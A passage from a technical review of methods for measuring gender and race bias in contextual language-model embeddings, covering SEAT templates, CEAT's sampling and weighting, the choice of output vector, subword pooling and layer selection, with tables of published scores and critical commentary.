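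Template tests produced more significant results than single-word tests but usually smaller effects. More results were significant partly because templates add data points, as with the Norwegian and Dutch transformers. Eight templates turn sixteen names into 128 data points. The smaller effects can arise even in CBoW, which can't interpret a sentence because it only averages fixed vectors. On European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, adding templates lowered its score from 1.41 to 0.52. The template words dilute each name, and the differences between templates widen the spread in the denominator of d. The same arithmetic may partly explain a lower SEAT score for a transformer.

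The templates may also carry more meaning than they should. May and colleagues compared two tests that ought to agree, one linking gender with math and the arts and the other with science and the arts. With templates, BERT's p-values were 10⁻⁵ for the math test and 0.14 for the science test, while GPT's were 0.89 and 10⁻⁴. The researchers suspect that the templates differ in how common they are and in how they interact with the inserted words. They also suspect that cosine similarity may be a poor measure of likeness for these models.

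They also wrote sentences meant to carry meaning, to test for a "double bind" in which people judge a woman in a typically male job as less competent than a man, or as less likable if she clearly succeeds. The competence test compares "John is an engineer." and "Amy is an engineer." with sentences such as "The engineer is competent." A positive effect size means that men are more closely associated with competence than women are. BERT's effect size was −0.81 for the words alone, 0.39 in bleached templates and 1.17 in the engineer sentences, with the same names and adjectives throughout. Only the 1.17 was significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, the three scores span about two points, which is about half the measure's range of roughly −2 to 2.

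May and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect bias, but a low score doesn't show that bias is absent, because different names or sentences might reveal an association that theirs missed. They also don't assume that a positive result carries over to other words and sentences.

### Natural sentences and CEAT

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dropped templates altogether. They point out that BERT fills the blank in "Men excel in ___" with *science* and the blank in "Women excel in ___" with *sports*, yet offers *wit* for both sexes in "The man/woman is known for his/her ___". A test with one fixed sentence could land on either kind. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) samples many sentences instead:

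1. For every target and attribute word, collect the sentences that contain it from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014.
2. Run the sentences through the model and keep the word's own vector from each. Guo and Caliskan took the last subword at the top layer, except in ELMo, where they summed the layers.
3. Draw one vector at random for each word. The career and family test has 32 words, so this gives 32 vectors from 32 unrelated sentences.
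4. Compute WEAT's effect size d from these vectors.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, normally 10,000 times.
6. Combine the effect sizes into a weighted average.

Sampling is unavoidable here. With only two sentences per word, 32 words already allow more than four billion combinations.

For the last step Guo and Caliskan borrowed a random-effects model from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that pools the results of separate studies. Such a model assumes that the studies have truly different effects, here because the sentences differ, and not one common effect blurred by chance. The combined effect size is

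CES = (v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + v_N d_N) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N), with vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Vᵢ is the variance within draw i, which they define as the square of the standard deviation in the denominator of d. The variance between draws, σ², takes three steps. With Wᵢ = 1/Vᵢ and sums over all draws,

Q = Σ Wᵢdᵢ² − (Σ Wᵢdᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ

c = Σ Wᵢ − Σ Wᵢ² / Σ Wᵢ

σ² = (Q − (N − 1)) / c, or 0 if Q is smaller than N − 1

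Suppose three draws give effect sizes of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.2, with within-draw variances of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.004. The values of W are 500, 250 and 250, which sum to 1,000. Then Q = 890 − 850²/1,000 = 167.5, and c = 1,000 − 375 = 625. The between-draw variance is (167.5 − 2)/625, or about 0.265. The weights v are 3.75, 3.72 and 3.72, and the combined effect size is 0.73.

The plain average of the three is also 0.73. The weights have almost no effect because of how CEAT defines Vᵢ. In an ordinary meta-analysis, Vᵢ measures the uncertainty of each effect size, and it would be roughly 0.25 or more for a standardized difference between two groups of eight. CEAT instead uses the variance of differences between cosines, which is tiny compared with σ², so the combined effect size is close to the mean of all the draws. This does little harm to the score, but the elaborate weighting makes the score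 look more refined than it is.

The p-values are a bigger problem, because a CEAT p-value mostly shows that the researcher drew enough samples to estimate the average precisely. The standard error is the square root of 1/Σvᵢ, or 0.30 in the example, which gives p = 0.014. With 10,000 draws like these three, the standard error would shrink to about 0.004 and p would be practically zero, even with no new names or attribute words. When Guo and Caliskan repeated their 56 main measurements with 1,000 draws, five effects that had been significant no longer were, all of them close to zero.

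### CEAT's results by model

Guo and Caliskan ran each test twice, once with sentences drawn at random for each model and once with the same fixed sentences for all four models. The table gives the random version first.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.27 / 1.31 | 0.92 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.36 / 0.34 |
| Math and arts, male and female terms | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.41 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.23 | −0.01 / −0.14 |
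| European and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.31 | −0.11 / −0.10 | −0.19 / 0.09 |
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.40 / 1.35 | 0.97 / 0.64 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 0.14 / 0.21 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.56 / 1.59 | 0.94 / 0.54 | 1.12 / 1.09 | −0.27 / −0.21 |

In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, only the career and family test detected bias, with a combined effect size close to 0.5, according to *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022).

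BERT's 0.92 is far above the 0.08 from SEAT, but the gap can't all be attributed to natural sentences. Guo and Caliskan used the word's own vector from a 12-layer BERT, while May and colleagues used the [CLS] vector from a 24-layer BERT. The comparison is cleaner for GPT because both studies took the top-layer vector of the last token, which for a name entered alone is the name's own last subword. GPT scored 0.22 for the lone names and 0.19 or 0.11 in Reddit sentences, so the text made little difference here.

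BERT also scores 0.92 with random Reddit sentences and 0.41 with fixed ones. Guo and Caliskan describe the differences between random and fixed sentences as low, which is true of the other three models but not of BERT. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.51 between two averages over 10,000 draws, since cutting the number of draws to 1,000 moved the random score only from 0.92 to 0.91. Something about how they selected or processed the fixed sentences must have affected the score, but they don't explain what.

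They rank ELMo as the most biased model, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2, and note that bias falls as the vectors depend more on context. Four models are weak evidence for that pattern, and GPT-2 fails the controls. It scores 0.14 on flowers and −0.27 on musical instruments, and the negative score would mean that its vectors associate pleasantness slightly more with weapons than with instruments. GPT-2's low scores elsewhere are therefore weak evidence that it has few stereotypes. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) give another reason for doubt in *VAST*. After they removed structure unrelated to meaning from a language model's vectors, eight of ten WEAT tests gave more stereotyped scores.

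### What the spread of scores adds

CEAT yields 10,000 effect sizes, and their distribution can be more informative than their average. For example, two models might both have a combined effect size of 0.2, but one has effect sizes that all lie between 0.1 and 0.3, while the other has half near 1.0 and half near −0.6. In the second model, the choice of sentences determines whether the test shows a strong stereotype or a reversed one. A researcher with a single template would see only one effect size and might report any of these values. Guo and Caliskan regard Tan and Celis's earlier template scores as individual samples from CEAT's distribution. Of the four models they tested, GPT-2 had the widest spread and ELMo the narrowest.

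The spread shows how much the score depends on which sentences happen to be drawn. Each draw mixes 32 unrelated sentences, so no effect size describes any one situation, and a wide spread doesn't mean that the model is prejudiced in some situations and fair in others.

Variation between sentences also lowers the average effect size, because the standard deviation over the target words in each draw includes differences between their sentences as well as between the names. In the first worked example, adding sentence noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each name's association lowers d from 1.55 to about 1.1, although the average gap between men and women is unchanged. A low CEAT score in a model with highly variable vectors may therefore reflect this noise rather than a weak stereotype, which is another possible explanation for GPT-2's results. Averaging several sentences per word before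 computing d would reduce the noise.

The sentences also add bias. Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that Reddit reflects the people who write there. If those users mention Amy mostly in stories about relationships and John mostly in stories about work, the vectors will reflect those contexts, and the test will measure bias in Reddit as well as in the model. Swapping the names in these sentences would separate the model's bias from Reddit's.

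A measurement of how a model behaves in use should include the text around the word. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* argues that bias in contextual vectors depends on the context in which people use them. Schuster and colleagues similarly recommend sentences from the intended field of application, or sentences without gender cues if there is no such field. Reddit comments from 2014 are a natural choice for a model that will read Reddit comments, but they are nearly as artificial as "This is Amy" for one that will read hospital records.

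### How much text surrounds the word

"Context window" has two meanings in this field. For a transformer, it is the amount of text the model receives at once, up to 512 tokens in BERT. For a static model, it is the number of words on each side of a given word that count as its context during training. Few experiments vary either one and then repeat an association test.

May and colleagues wrote items that could be used to test how text length affects measured bias in transformers. Their longest double-bind items introduce Donna or another person as an assistant vice president of sales at an aircraft company, list the products that person is responsible for, and end with their performance review. Shorter versions leave out some of these sentences. May and colleagues put the full results in a data file but don't discuss the effect of length in the paper. Each added sentence also gives new information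 about the person, so length alone couldn't explain a change in the score.

The inputs that Schuster and colleagues compared also differ in length, style and content. Dictionary examples are often just phrases, such as "friendly advice", while the generated sentences average 20 words. A proper test of the effect of length would trim the same natural passages to 5, 10, 20 and 50 words around the target word.

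The training window of a static model should affect bias because it determines which nearby words count as context. In the sentence "Donna left the office early to pick up her children," *office* is three words from *Donna* and *children* is nine. A window of eight around *Donna* includes *office* but not *children*, while a window of ten includes both, though GloVe gives distant neighbours less weight. Caliskan and colleagues' GloVe vectors used a window of ten, and *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) lists a window of eight.

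*Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (2019) comes close to the missing experiment, which would train the same model on the same text with several window sizes. Its bias score compares how often a word occurs near female words and near male words, using windows of 5 to 15 words on each side and an unlimited window that gives distant words less weight. Small windows give more specific information about the word, while large ones pick up the topic of the passage. If the unlimited window weighted all distances equally, *doctor* and *nurse* would occur "near" exactly the same gendered words and the measured bias would disappear. However, these scores come from counts in text, not from word vectors. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) studies bias in word vectors but leaves the influence of such training settings to future research.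 It is therefore reasonable to expect that window size affects the bias measured in word vectors, but there is no good basis yet for estimating how much.

### Words with several senses

A search for natural sentences containing a word can return some that use it in a different sense, a problem that templates mostly avoid. For example, *Bill* is one of the eight men's names in WEAT's career and family test, and a search for it can return sentences about invoices and draft laws. Guo and Caliskan nevertheless maintain that the words on WEAT's lists are unambiguous because experts chose them.

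In *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022) studied ambiguity with sense embeddings, which give each meaning of a word its own vector. Their main example is *black*, which can refer to race or to colour. They used two static collections of sense vectors, LMMS and ARES, and averaged each word's senses to imitate an ordinary static embedding. The averaged LMMS vector for *black* necessarily has the same bias score in both uses, 5.36 on their scale. With separate vectors, the score is 4.64 for race and 1.64 for colour. In ARES, the scores for the two senses are much closer, at 5.67 and 4.83.

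They also adapted WEAT by taking the highest cosine among all combinations of two words' senses. This raised the LMMS score from 1.63 to 2.00 for flowers and insects, and from 1.52 to 1.83 for math, art and gender. They conclude that a word's senses can be biased even where the word-level test finds no bias. The comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the senses, because it sets an average against a maximum, and picking the closest pair could raise the score by itself. A score of 2.00 is also the highest possible in WEAT. The career and family test is missing because LMMS and ARES have no vectors for personal names.

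Zhou and colleagues tested BERT by comparing sentence probabilities instead of cosines. They wrote pairs of sentences such as "Black people are arrogant" and "Black people are friendly", or "The black dress is ugly" and "The black dress is elegant", and counted how often the model gave the unfavourable sentence the higher probability. The 12-layer BERT did so in about 60% of the pairs about race and 43% of those about colour, so it distinguishes the senses without separate vectors for them. The 24-layer BERT did so in only 32% of the pairs about race. The test used one target word and four templates, so the results are probably sensitive to the wording.

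### When the sentence states a person's gender

All these methods assume that a word's vector responds to its sentence in a meaningful way. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested this assumption for gender in *Is She Even Relevant?*. They trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on 26 million words from 508 books. To find a gender direction, they took the final-layer vectors of words such as *father* and *mother* in natural sentences and trained a linear classifier to separate the male words from the female ones. The classifier was just over 92% accurate.

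Then they gave the model short sentences like *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber") and checked whether the vector for the job fell on the male or female side. It matched the subject's gender in 82.5% of sentences that fit the stereotype and 43.7% of those that didn't, with the stereotype defined by who holds the job in the Netherlands. Many Dutch job nouns have a basic form for everyone and a form with a suffix for women only. When a woman had a typically male job, the vector matched her gender in 9% of cases without the suffix and 83% with it.

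Klein and colleagues' figures show more directly that changing *he* to *she* had almost no effect on how the classifier sorted the job. For typically male jobs in the basic form, the vector fell on the male side in 93% of sentences about men and 91% of sentences about women. For typically female jobs, it did so in 40% of sentences about men and 40% of sentences about women.

The vectors may still depend on context in other ways. Ethayarajh found that a word's vectors in BERT differ a great deal between sentences, but they can do so without moving along a particular gender direction. The Dutch model learned from less than 1% as much text as the original BERT, so the English model may respond better to gender cues in a sentence. Klein and colleagues examined only the job noun's vector in the final layer, and the model may keep the information that the plumber is a woman at another position,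 such as that of *zij*.

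## Choosing which output vector stands for the word

A transformer returns a vector for every token in a sentence, so researchers have to choose which one represents the word. This choice alone can reverse the result of the test that compares male and female names against career and family words. Tan and Celis, in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, ran the same template sentences through the same 12-layer BERT and got d = −0.74 with the [CLS] vector and d = 0.67 with the name's vector.

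### The candidates

If BERT splits the name as before, "This is Latisha." becomes eight tokens: [CLS], *This*, *is*, *La*, *##tish*, *##a*, the full stop and [SEP]. Researchers have taken the following outputs from such sentences:

- *The [CLS] vector.* SEAT uses this for BERT.
- *The last token.* In GPT and GPT-2, this is the only position with access to the whole sentence.
- *The mean over the sentence.* This averages the vectors at all positions, as SEAT does for ELMo.
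- *The target-token vector.* This is the output at the position of the word itself. If the word has several pieces, it can be the vector of the first piece (Tan and Celis), that of the last (Guo and Caliskan), or the mean of them all. Ge and colleagues used the mean and left [CLS] and [SEP] out of it.

### How a sentence vector mixes the word with its template

The mixing is easiest to calculate for a mean of static vectors. Suppose every word's vector has length 1 and the vectors in a sentence are at right angles to one another. Suppose also that *John* has an association with career over family of 0.10, *Amy* has one of 0.02, and *this* and *is* together contribute 0.10. The mean of the three vectors in "This is John" points in the same direction as their sum, which has length √3, so the sentence has an association of 0.20/√3, or 0.115. "This is Amy" has an association of 0.12/√3, or 0.069.

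Suppose that in a second template, "John is a person", the three template words contribute −0.06. The sum of the four vectors has length 2, so John's sentence scores 0.02 and Amy's scores −0.02. John scores higher than Amy within each template, but John in the second template scores lower than Amy in the first. The effect size over the four sentences is 0.73. If both names had appeared only in copies of the first template, it would have been 1.73, the maximum for four data points.

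No fixed formula determines how much the name contributes to the [CLS] vector, because the attention weights depend on the sentence. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) describes this vector as a summary of the sentence's meaning, but even a perfect summary of "Amy is here." would be partly about Amy's presence.

### Context in the target-token vector

Using only the vector at the name leaves the template's other tokens out of the average, but the template still influences that vector through attention. Tan and Celis's results for the likability half of the "double bind" test suggest that this influence can be large. With target-token vectors, BERT-base scored 0.64 in bleached templates and 1.29 in sentences such as "Amy is an engineer with superior technical skills." BERT-large went from 0.13 to −0.78. The names and adjectives stayed the same, but the sentences around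 the adjectives changed as well as those around the names.

Each token in GPT attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so *Amy* has exactly the same vector in "Amy is here.", "Amy is there." and "Amy is a person.", and these three templates add no information about the name. Tan and Celis use the vector of a word's first subword, which for the same reason can't reflect the rest of the word. If the tokenizer cut both *harpsichord* and *harpoon* after *harp*, GPT would give them identical vectors in the same template, even though they are on opposite sides of the musical instruments and weapons test.

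### Sentence vectors against target-token vectors

Tan and Celis tested whether the sentence vector hides bias that the word's own vector would show. They kept SEAT's templates and WEAT's formulas and added tests on race and on combinations of race and gender. For each test they calculated d from the word alone, from a sentence vector and from the target-token vector. The sentence vector was [CLS] for BERT, the last token for GPT and GPT-2, and the mean for ELMo. All BERT and GPT vectors came from the top layer.

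BERT-base's scores on some of the tests were:

| Test | GloVe, word alone | BERT-base, word alone | BERT-base, sentence vector | BERT-base, target token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.81 | −0.49 | −0.74 | 0.67 |
| Science and arts, male and female terms | 1.24 | −0.23 | 0.11 | 1.02 |
| Math and arts, male and female terms | 1.06 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.53 | −0.14 | −0.29 | 0.78 |
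| European American men's and African American women's names, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.48 | 1.19 | 1.48 | 0.42 |

On career and family, BERT-base's score of 0.67 is significant at the 0.01 level that Tan and Celis used, but its other two scores are not. On science and arts, −0.23 and 0.11 are not significant, but 1.02 must be, because a lower score of 0.67 was significant for the larger GPT-2 on the same test with the same number of sentences. Both GloVe scores are significant.

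Tan and Celis also report that no negative score on any test was significant. WEAT's formula for p guarantees this, because when a score is negative, at least half of the random divisions give a larger test statistic. A test for effects in either direction would count −0.74 as significant too, since it is further from zero than 0.67 and comes from the same number of sentences. So the [CLS] vector gave an association about as strong as the stereotype found with the target token, but in the opposite direction.

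Templates also lower the p-values of both scores by adding data points. With only sixteen data points, a d of 0.67 would have a p-value of about 0.1.

The reversal also occurs only in BERT-base. The next table gives each model's career and family scores and the share of all tests on which its score was significant.

| Model | Word alone | Sentence vector | Target token | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
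| CBoW (GloVe) | 1.81 | 1.74 | – | 58% |
| ELMo | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.10 | 8% |
| BERT-base | −0.49 | −0.74 | 0.67 | 48% |
| BERT-large | −0.51 | −0.57 | −0.04 | 33% |
| GPT | −0.10 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 35% |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 32% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | −0.27 | 0.25 | −0.26 | 23% |

ELMo's low scores are unreliable: *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022) traced them to a coding error. Software may also have affected GPT's scores. Tan and Celis got a sentence score of 1.04, three times the 0.35 that May and colleagues got on the same test with a different implementation of the model.

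The percentages in the last column combine all the ways of extracting a vector, so they can't show which vector detects more bias. Tan and Celis count 92 tests: 32 with sentence vectors, the same 32 with target-token vectors, and 28 with words alone. GloVe has no target-token version, so it has only 60 tests. The percentages also hide differences between types of bias. BERT-base had significant scores on 32% of the gender tests, 58% of the race tests and 71% of the tests that combined the two.

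For the question of which vector detects more, Tan and Celis compared the sentence and target-token results directly. In 93 cases at least one of the two was significant:

- 34 cases were significant only with the target-token vector
- 24 only with the sentence vector
- 35 with both

They conclude that researchers should use both. A peer reviewer of *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* disliked counting significant results at all and suggested looking at effect sizes.

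The target token has only a slight advantage in these counts. If the 58 cases in which the vectors disagreed were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 24 would occur about a quarter of the time. The rate of agreement is more informative. Across 32 tests and six models, the two vectors matched on whether the result was significant in 134 of 192 comparisons, or 70%. About 55% would be expected by chance, given how often each vector produced a significant result.

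The instruments and weapons control is useful here too, because a higher score is not necessarily more accurate. BERT-base passes it with the target token (0.78) and fails it with [CLS] (−0.29), which is a good reason to prefer the target token for this model. The result is reversed for GPT, which scores 1.37 with the last token and 0.14 with the target token. This may be partly because Tan and Celis use the word's first subword as the target token, which can't draw on the whole word as the last token can. The smaller GPT-2 also passes with the last token (0.90) and fails with the target token (−0.49).

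The flowers and insects control is harder to interpret. BERT-base scores 1.00 with the target token and −0.22 with the sentence vector. However, the published sentence scores for all six contextual models are within 0.02 of the scores for the words alone. No other test shows this pattern, so the sentence figures may be a mistake.

### Do different vectors rank word lists in the same order?

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues compared the vectors without relying on significance. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2022), they tested gendered words against professions and kept the model fixed, using a version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters. Their procedure had four steps:

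1. Take a list of stereotypically male professions and a list of stereotypically female ones.
2. Draw ten professions at random from each list, and repeat this until there are 20 pairs of subsets.
3. Calculate a SEAT score for each pair with every extraction method, which gives 20 scores per method.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the 20 scores from one method and the 20 from another.

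Some subsets should contain more strongly stereotyped professions than others. In the preprint of the study, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) reason that two accurate methods should rank the subsets by bias in the same order, so if the rankings differ, at least one method is inaccurate.

They compared six methods. Two used the [CLS] vector, with the word alone or in templates. The other four used the word's own vector: the first subword in templates, the mean subword in templates, the mean subword with the word alone, and the mean subword with the word alone, averaged over the first four layers. The correlations for five of them were:

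| | First subword, templates | Mean subword, alone | Mean subword, templates | Mean subword, alone, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS], templates | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| First subword, templates | | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Mean subword, alone | | | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Mean subword, templates | | | | 0.79 |

The sixth method, [CLS] with the word alone, correlated significantly with only one of the others (0.68). Its correlation with the other [CLS] method, which uses templates, was only 0.32. The four methods based on the word's own vector correlated fairly well with one another, even when they used different text or layers.

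These figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 pairs of subsets. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 0.8 for the 0.53 figure and about 0.76 to 0.96 for the 0.90 figure. The true intervals are probably wider, because subsets drawn from the same lists share professions.

Two methods' scores can also correlate when both methods are wrong. All six methods use the same model and formula, and an irrelevant property of the professions, such as how common the words are, could push several methods' scores in the same direction. Scores can even correlate perfectly when they show opposite biases. If one method gives three subsets scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and another gives them −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, the correlation is 1, but the direction of bias is reversed for every subset. This experiment therefore could not have detected a reversal like Tan and Celis's if it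 had affected all the subsets equally.

Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. Random subsets of the same lists may differ very little in how stereotyped they are, in which case most of the variation between their scores would be noise and even two good methods would correlate weakly. The [CLS] results are still worrying, because the other four methods were tested on the same subsets and produced much more consistent scores.

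### Eleven templates under two kinds of vector

In a second experiment, Delobelle and colleagues compared 11 templates on the same 20 pairs of subsets. Eight were bleached sentences in the style of SEAT, such as "This is the _." and "The _ is a person." A ninth, "The _ is a …", ended in a hidden word. The last two, "The _ is an engineer." and "The _ is a nurse with superior technical skills.", were meant to carry meaning. If the bleached templates add no meaning, they should all rank the subsets the same way.

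Eleven templates form 55 pairs. With [CLS] vectors, the correlation between the two templates was significant for 20 pairs, and three of those correlations were negative. With target-token vectors, it was significant for 34 pairs and always positive. The average correlation over all pairs was 0.23 with [CLS] and 0.50 with the target token.

With the [CLS] vector, some correlations between templates were surprisingly low. "There is the _." and "The _ is there." contain the same words, but their correlation was −0.07. "The _ is a person." had a correlation of −0.48 with "It is the _.", so a set of professions that looked strongly biased in one tended to look weakly biased in the other. A ranking based on the [CLS] vector and only one of these templates therefore depends heavily on which template is used.

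The target token is clearly more stable, but an average correlation of 0.50 is far from perfect agreement. The preprint had predicted imperfect agreement, on the grounds that attention leaves information about the context in the word's vector.

Delobelle and colleagues also measured directly how neutral the templates are. They looked at the probabilities that BERT assigns to words in the template's blank, and compared them with the probabilities for "This is the _." using relative entropy:

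D = Σ p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability of word v in the template, q(v) is its probability in "This is the _.", and the sum runs over a set of words. D is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. For gendered words, D was 0.72 for the nurse sentence and 1.49 for the engineer sentence. The template with the hidden word is supposedly bleached, but its D was 0.83, higher than that of the nurse sentence. D was between 0.05 and 0.22 for the other seven SEAT-style templates.

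A low D doesn't make a template safe to use with [CLS]. For gendered words, D was 0.17 for "The _ is a person." and 0.05 for "It is the _.", yet these are the two templates whose correlation was −0.48. Over BERT's whole vocabulary, D was 2.35 for the first and 0.73 for the second, according to the preprint. So a sentence can be almost neutral about gender and still change BERT's predictions in many other ways, and the [CLS] vector may reflect all of them.

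### First, last or mean subword

If the tokenizer splits the word, a measurer who takes the target-token vector must also decide how to get one vector from the pieces. In a made-up two-dimensional example, the career words point along the first axis and the family words along the second, and the pieces of *Latisha* have the vectors (3, 4) for *La*, (4, 3) for *##tish* and (0, 5) for *##a*. The association with career over family is −0.20 for the first piece, −1.00 for the last, and −0.36 for the mean of the three vectors, (2.33, 4).

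The three methods give the same vector for a word that isn't split into pieces. They should differ most for rare names and long words, which are more likely to be split, and in the lower layers, where attention has spread less information between the pieces.

Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, found this pattern in tasks with correct answers. They trained small classifiers on vectors from two multilingual transformers, mBERT and XLM-R, to recognise grammatical features, parts of speech and names. The gap in accuracy between the first and last subword was larger in lower layers and in languages with many word endings. For identifying the grammatical case of Finnish nouns, accuracy with mBERT's layer 6 was 33% with the first subword and 91% with the last, because Finnish marks case at the end of the noun. For identifying the form of English verbs, it was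 84% with the first subword, 91% with the last and 90% with the mean.

Husse and Spitz saw no apparent effect of pooling on bias scores in English, even though English names can also carry information in their endings. In Delobelle and colleagues' experiment, the first subword and the mean of the subwords had the highest correlation of all, 0.90.

Both results are probably due partly to how few English words are split. In Ács and colleagues' data, mBERT split 14% of them. Husse and Spitz found that every word in the career and family test is in BERT's vocabulary, so pooling can't make any difference for that model and test. A null result averaged over tests like this one is weak evidence that pooling doesn't matter for rare names.

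The race tests are the main concern. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, avoided pooling by removing every word that wasn't in BERT's vocabulary, which left only five of the African American names. Without that step, most of the European American names are single tokens and most of the African American names are split into subwords, so part of the measured difference could come from the tokenizer. Taking the first subword makes this worse, because a piece such as *La* also begins many unrelated words.

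Kurita and colleagues' approach removes this problem but makes the test very small. With final-layer vectors from BERT-base, they got d = 1.00 for the remaining European American and African American names, which was not significant. Their career and family score of 0.50 was also not significant, although it had the same sign as Tan and Celis's target-token score. An alternative measure based on BERT's predicted probabilities gave a significant score of 1.13.

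Chinese is a contrary case, though the evidence concerns grammar, not bias. Using XLM-RoBERTa, which splits 89% of Chinese words, Ács and colleagues measured part-of-speech accuracy of 92.6% with the first subword and 95.3% with either the last subword or the mean. A bias test could be even more sensitive to this choice, because a single character may carry its own gender association. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) points out that the Chinese word for *soldier* begins with a character that means "man" or "warrior".

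## Choosing the layer

After pooling a word's subwords, a researcher using BERT-base still has 13 vectors for the word, one for each layer from 0 to 12, and has to pick one or combine several. The choice can change the measured bias a lot or hardly at all. In España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño's experiment, moving from layer 0 to layer 11 eliminated BERT's modest positive score on flowers and insects but barely changed its score on musical instruments and weapons.

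### The usual choices

- *Layer 0.* The input embeddings are the closest thing in BERT to the static vectors for which WEAT was made. *Global Voices, Local Biases* includes them among its methods.
- *The first four layers, averaged.* Charlesworth and colleagues tried this, as did Delobelle and colleagues. The argument for it is that the lower layers hold most of what BERT has learned about a word's general meaning.
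- *The second-to-last layer.* The last layer is the most specialised for predicting hidden tokens, so the one below it may keep more general information. In Devlin and colleagues' search for names in news text, it did slightly better than the last layer.
- *The last layer.* This is the model's output, which other software normally receives, and it has been through every round of attention. Kurita and colleagues, Guo and Caliskan, and Ono and colleagues all took BERT's vectors from it.
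- *All layers together.* This avoids having to defend any one layer. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* runs WEAT on each layer of BERT and averages the scores.

Much of the evidence for using the lower layers comes from Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*. They made static vectors from BERT models for six languages by averaging each word's vectors from layer 0 up to some layer n. They then tested the vectors on five tasks, such as judging how similar two words are and translating single words. When each word was entered without context, averaging up to layer 6 gave a mean correlation of 0.561 with human similarity ratings, while averaging the top six layers gave 0.218. Extending the average from layer 0 to the highest layers improved scores little and sometimes lowered them. Layer 0 alone also performed poorly.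 The best n varied with the language and the task.

These tasks don't measure stereotypes, but the similarity task, like WEAT, compares two words by the cosine between their vectors. If the cosines in BERT's top layers reflect meaning poorly, a WEAT score from those layers is hard to interpret, whether high or low.

### What layer 0 leaves out

Layer 0 comes before any attention, so a word's vector there doesn't depend on the neighbouring words and can't distinguish one use of the word from another. SEAT's templates therefore make almost no difference at this layer, since they can change a name's vector only by changing its position. Researchers who use this layer don't need to decide which sentences to use, but the score then describes only what the model stores about a word before it processes any text.

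*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) trained classifiers to identify, from a word's vector, what class of thing the word stands for in its sentence. Results were four percentage points better at layer 1 than at layer 0, and context had the strongest effect in the lower layers.

### One vector per word from many sentences

Bommasani and colleagues compared the layers by turning each one into a static table of word vectors. For every word, they sampled sentences from English Wikipedia, ran them through the model, and pooled the vectors of the word's subwords in each sentence. They then took the minimum, maximum or mean over all the sentences to get a single vector, called an aggregated embedding. They also tested vectors for words entered alone. They used nine sets of pretrained weights from the BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT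 families.

The quality of these vectors was tested on four datasets, with 4,917 pairs made from 2,005 words, in which people had rated how similar or related the two words in each pair are. The score is the Spearman correlation between the ratings and the vectors' cosine similarities, which compares how the two rank the pairs. Taking the mean worked best for both subwords and sentences in every model, and the aggregated embeddings scored clearly higher than the vectors for words alone.

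The total number of sentences ranged from 10,000 to 1 million, or about 5 to 500 per word on average. Common words got far more sentences than rare ones, because Bommasani and colleagues sampled from all the sentences that contained any of the words. A word that appeared in none of the sampled sentences kept the vector it had when entered alone. The table gives the highest correlation for each dataset, with the layer that produced it in brackets.

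| Model | Sentences | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | – | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.442 | 0.364 |
| GloVe | – | 0.687 | 0.607 | 0.371 | 0.227 |
| BERT-base | 10,000 | 0.517 (1) | 0.683 (1) | 0.457 (1) | 0.304 (1) |
| BERT-base | 100,000 | 0.698 (1) | 0.702 (1) | 0.501 (3) | 0.349 (3) |
| BERT-base | 1 million | 0.724 (1) | 0.705 (1) | 0.513 (3) | 0.395 (4) |
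| BERT-large | 100,000 | 0.775 (2) | 0.718 (6) | 0.504 (1) | 0.369 (9) |
| BERT-large | 1 million | 0.777 (2) | 0.730 (6) | 0.524 (15) | 0.428 (10) |

With 100,000 sentences, BERT-base did best in layers 0 to 3, and its scores dropped sharply above layer 3. With more sentences, the best layer tended to move up. It went from layer 1 to layer 4 for BERT-base on SimVerb-3500, and from layer 1 to layer 15 for BERT-large on SimLex-999. On WS353, the best layer didn't move in either model.

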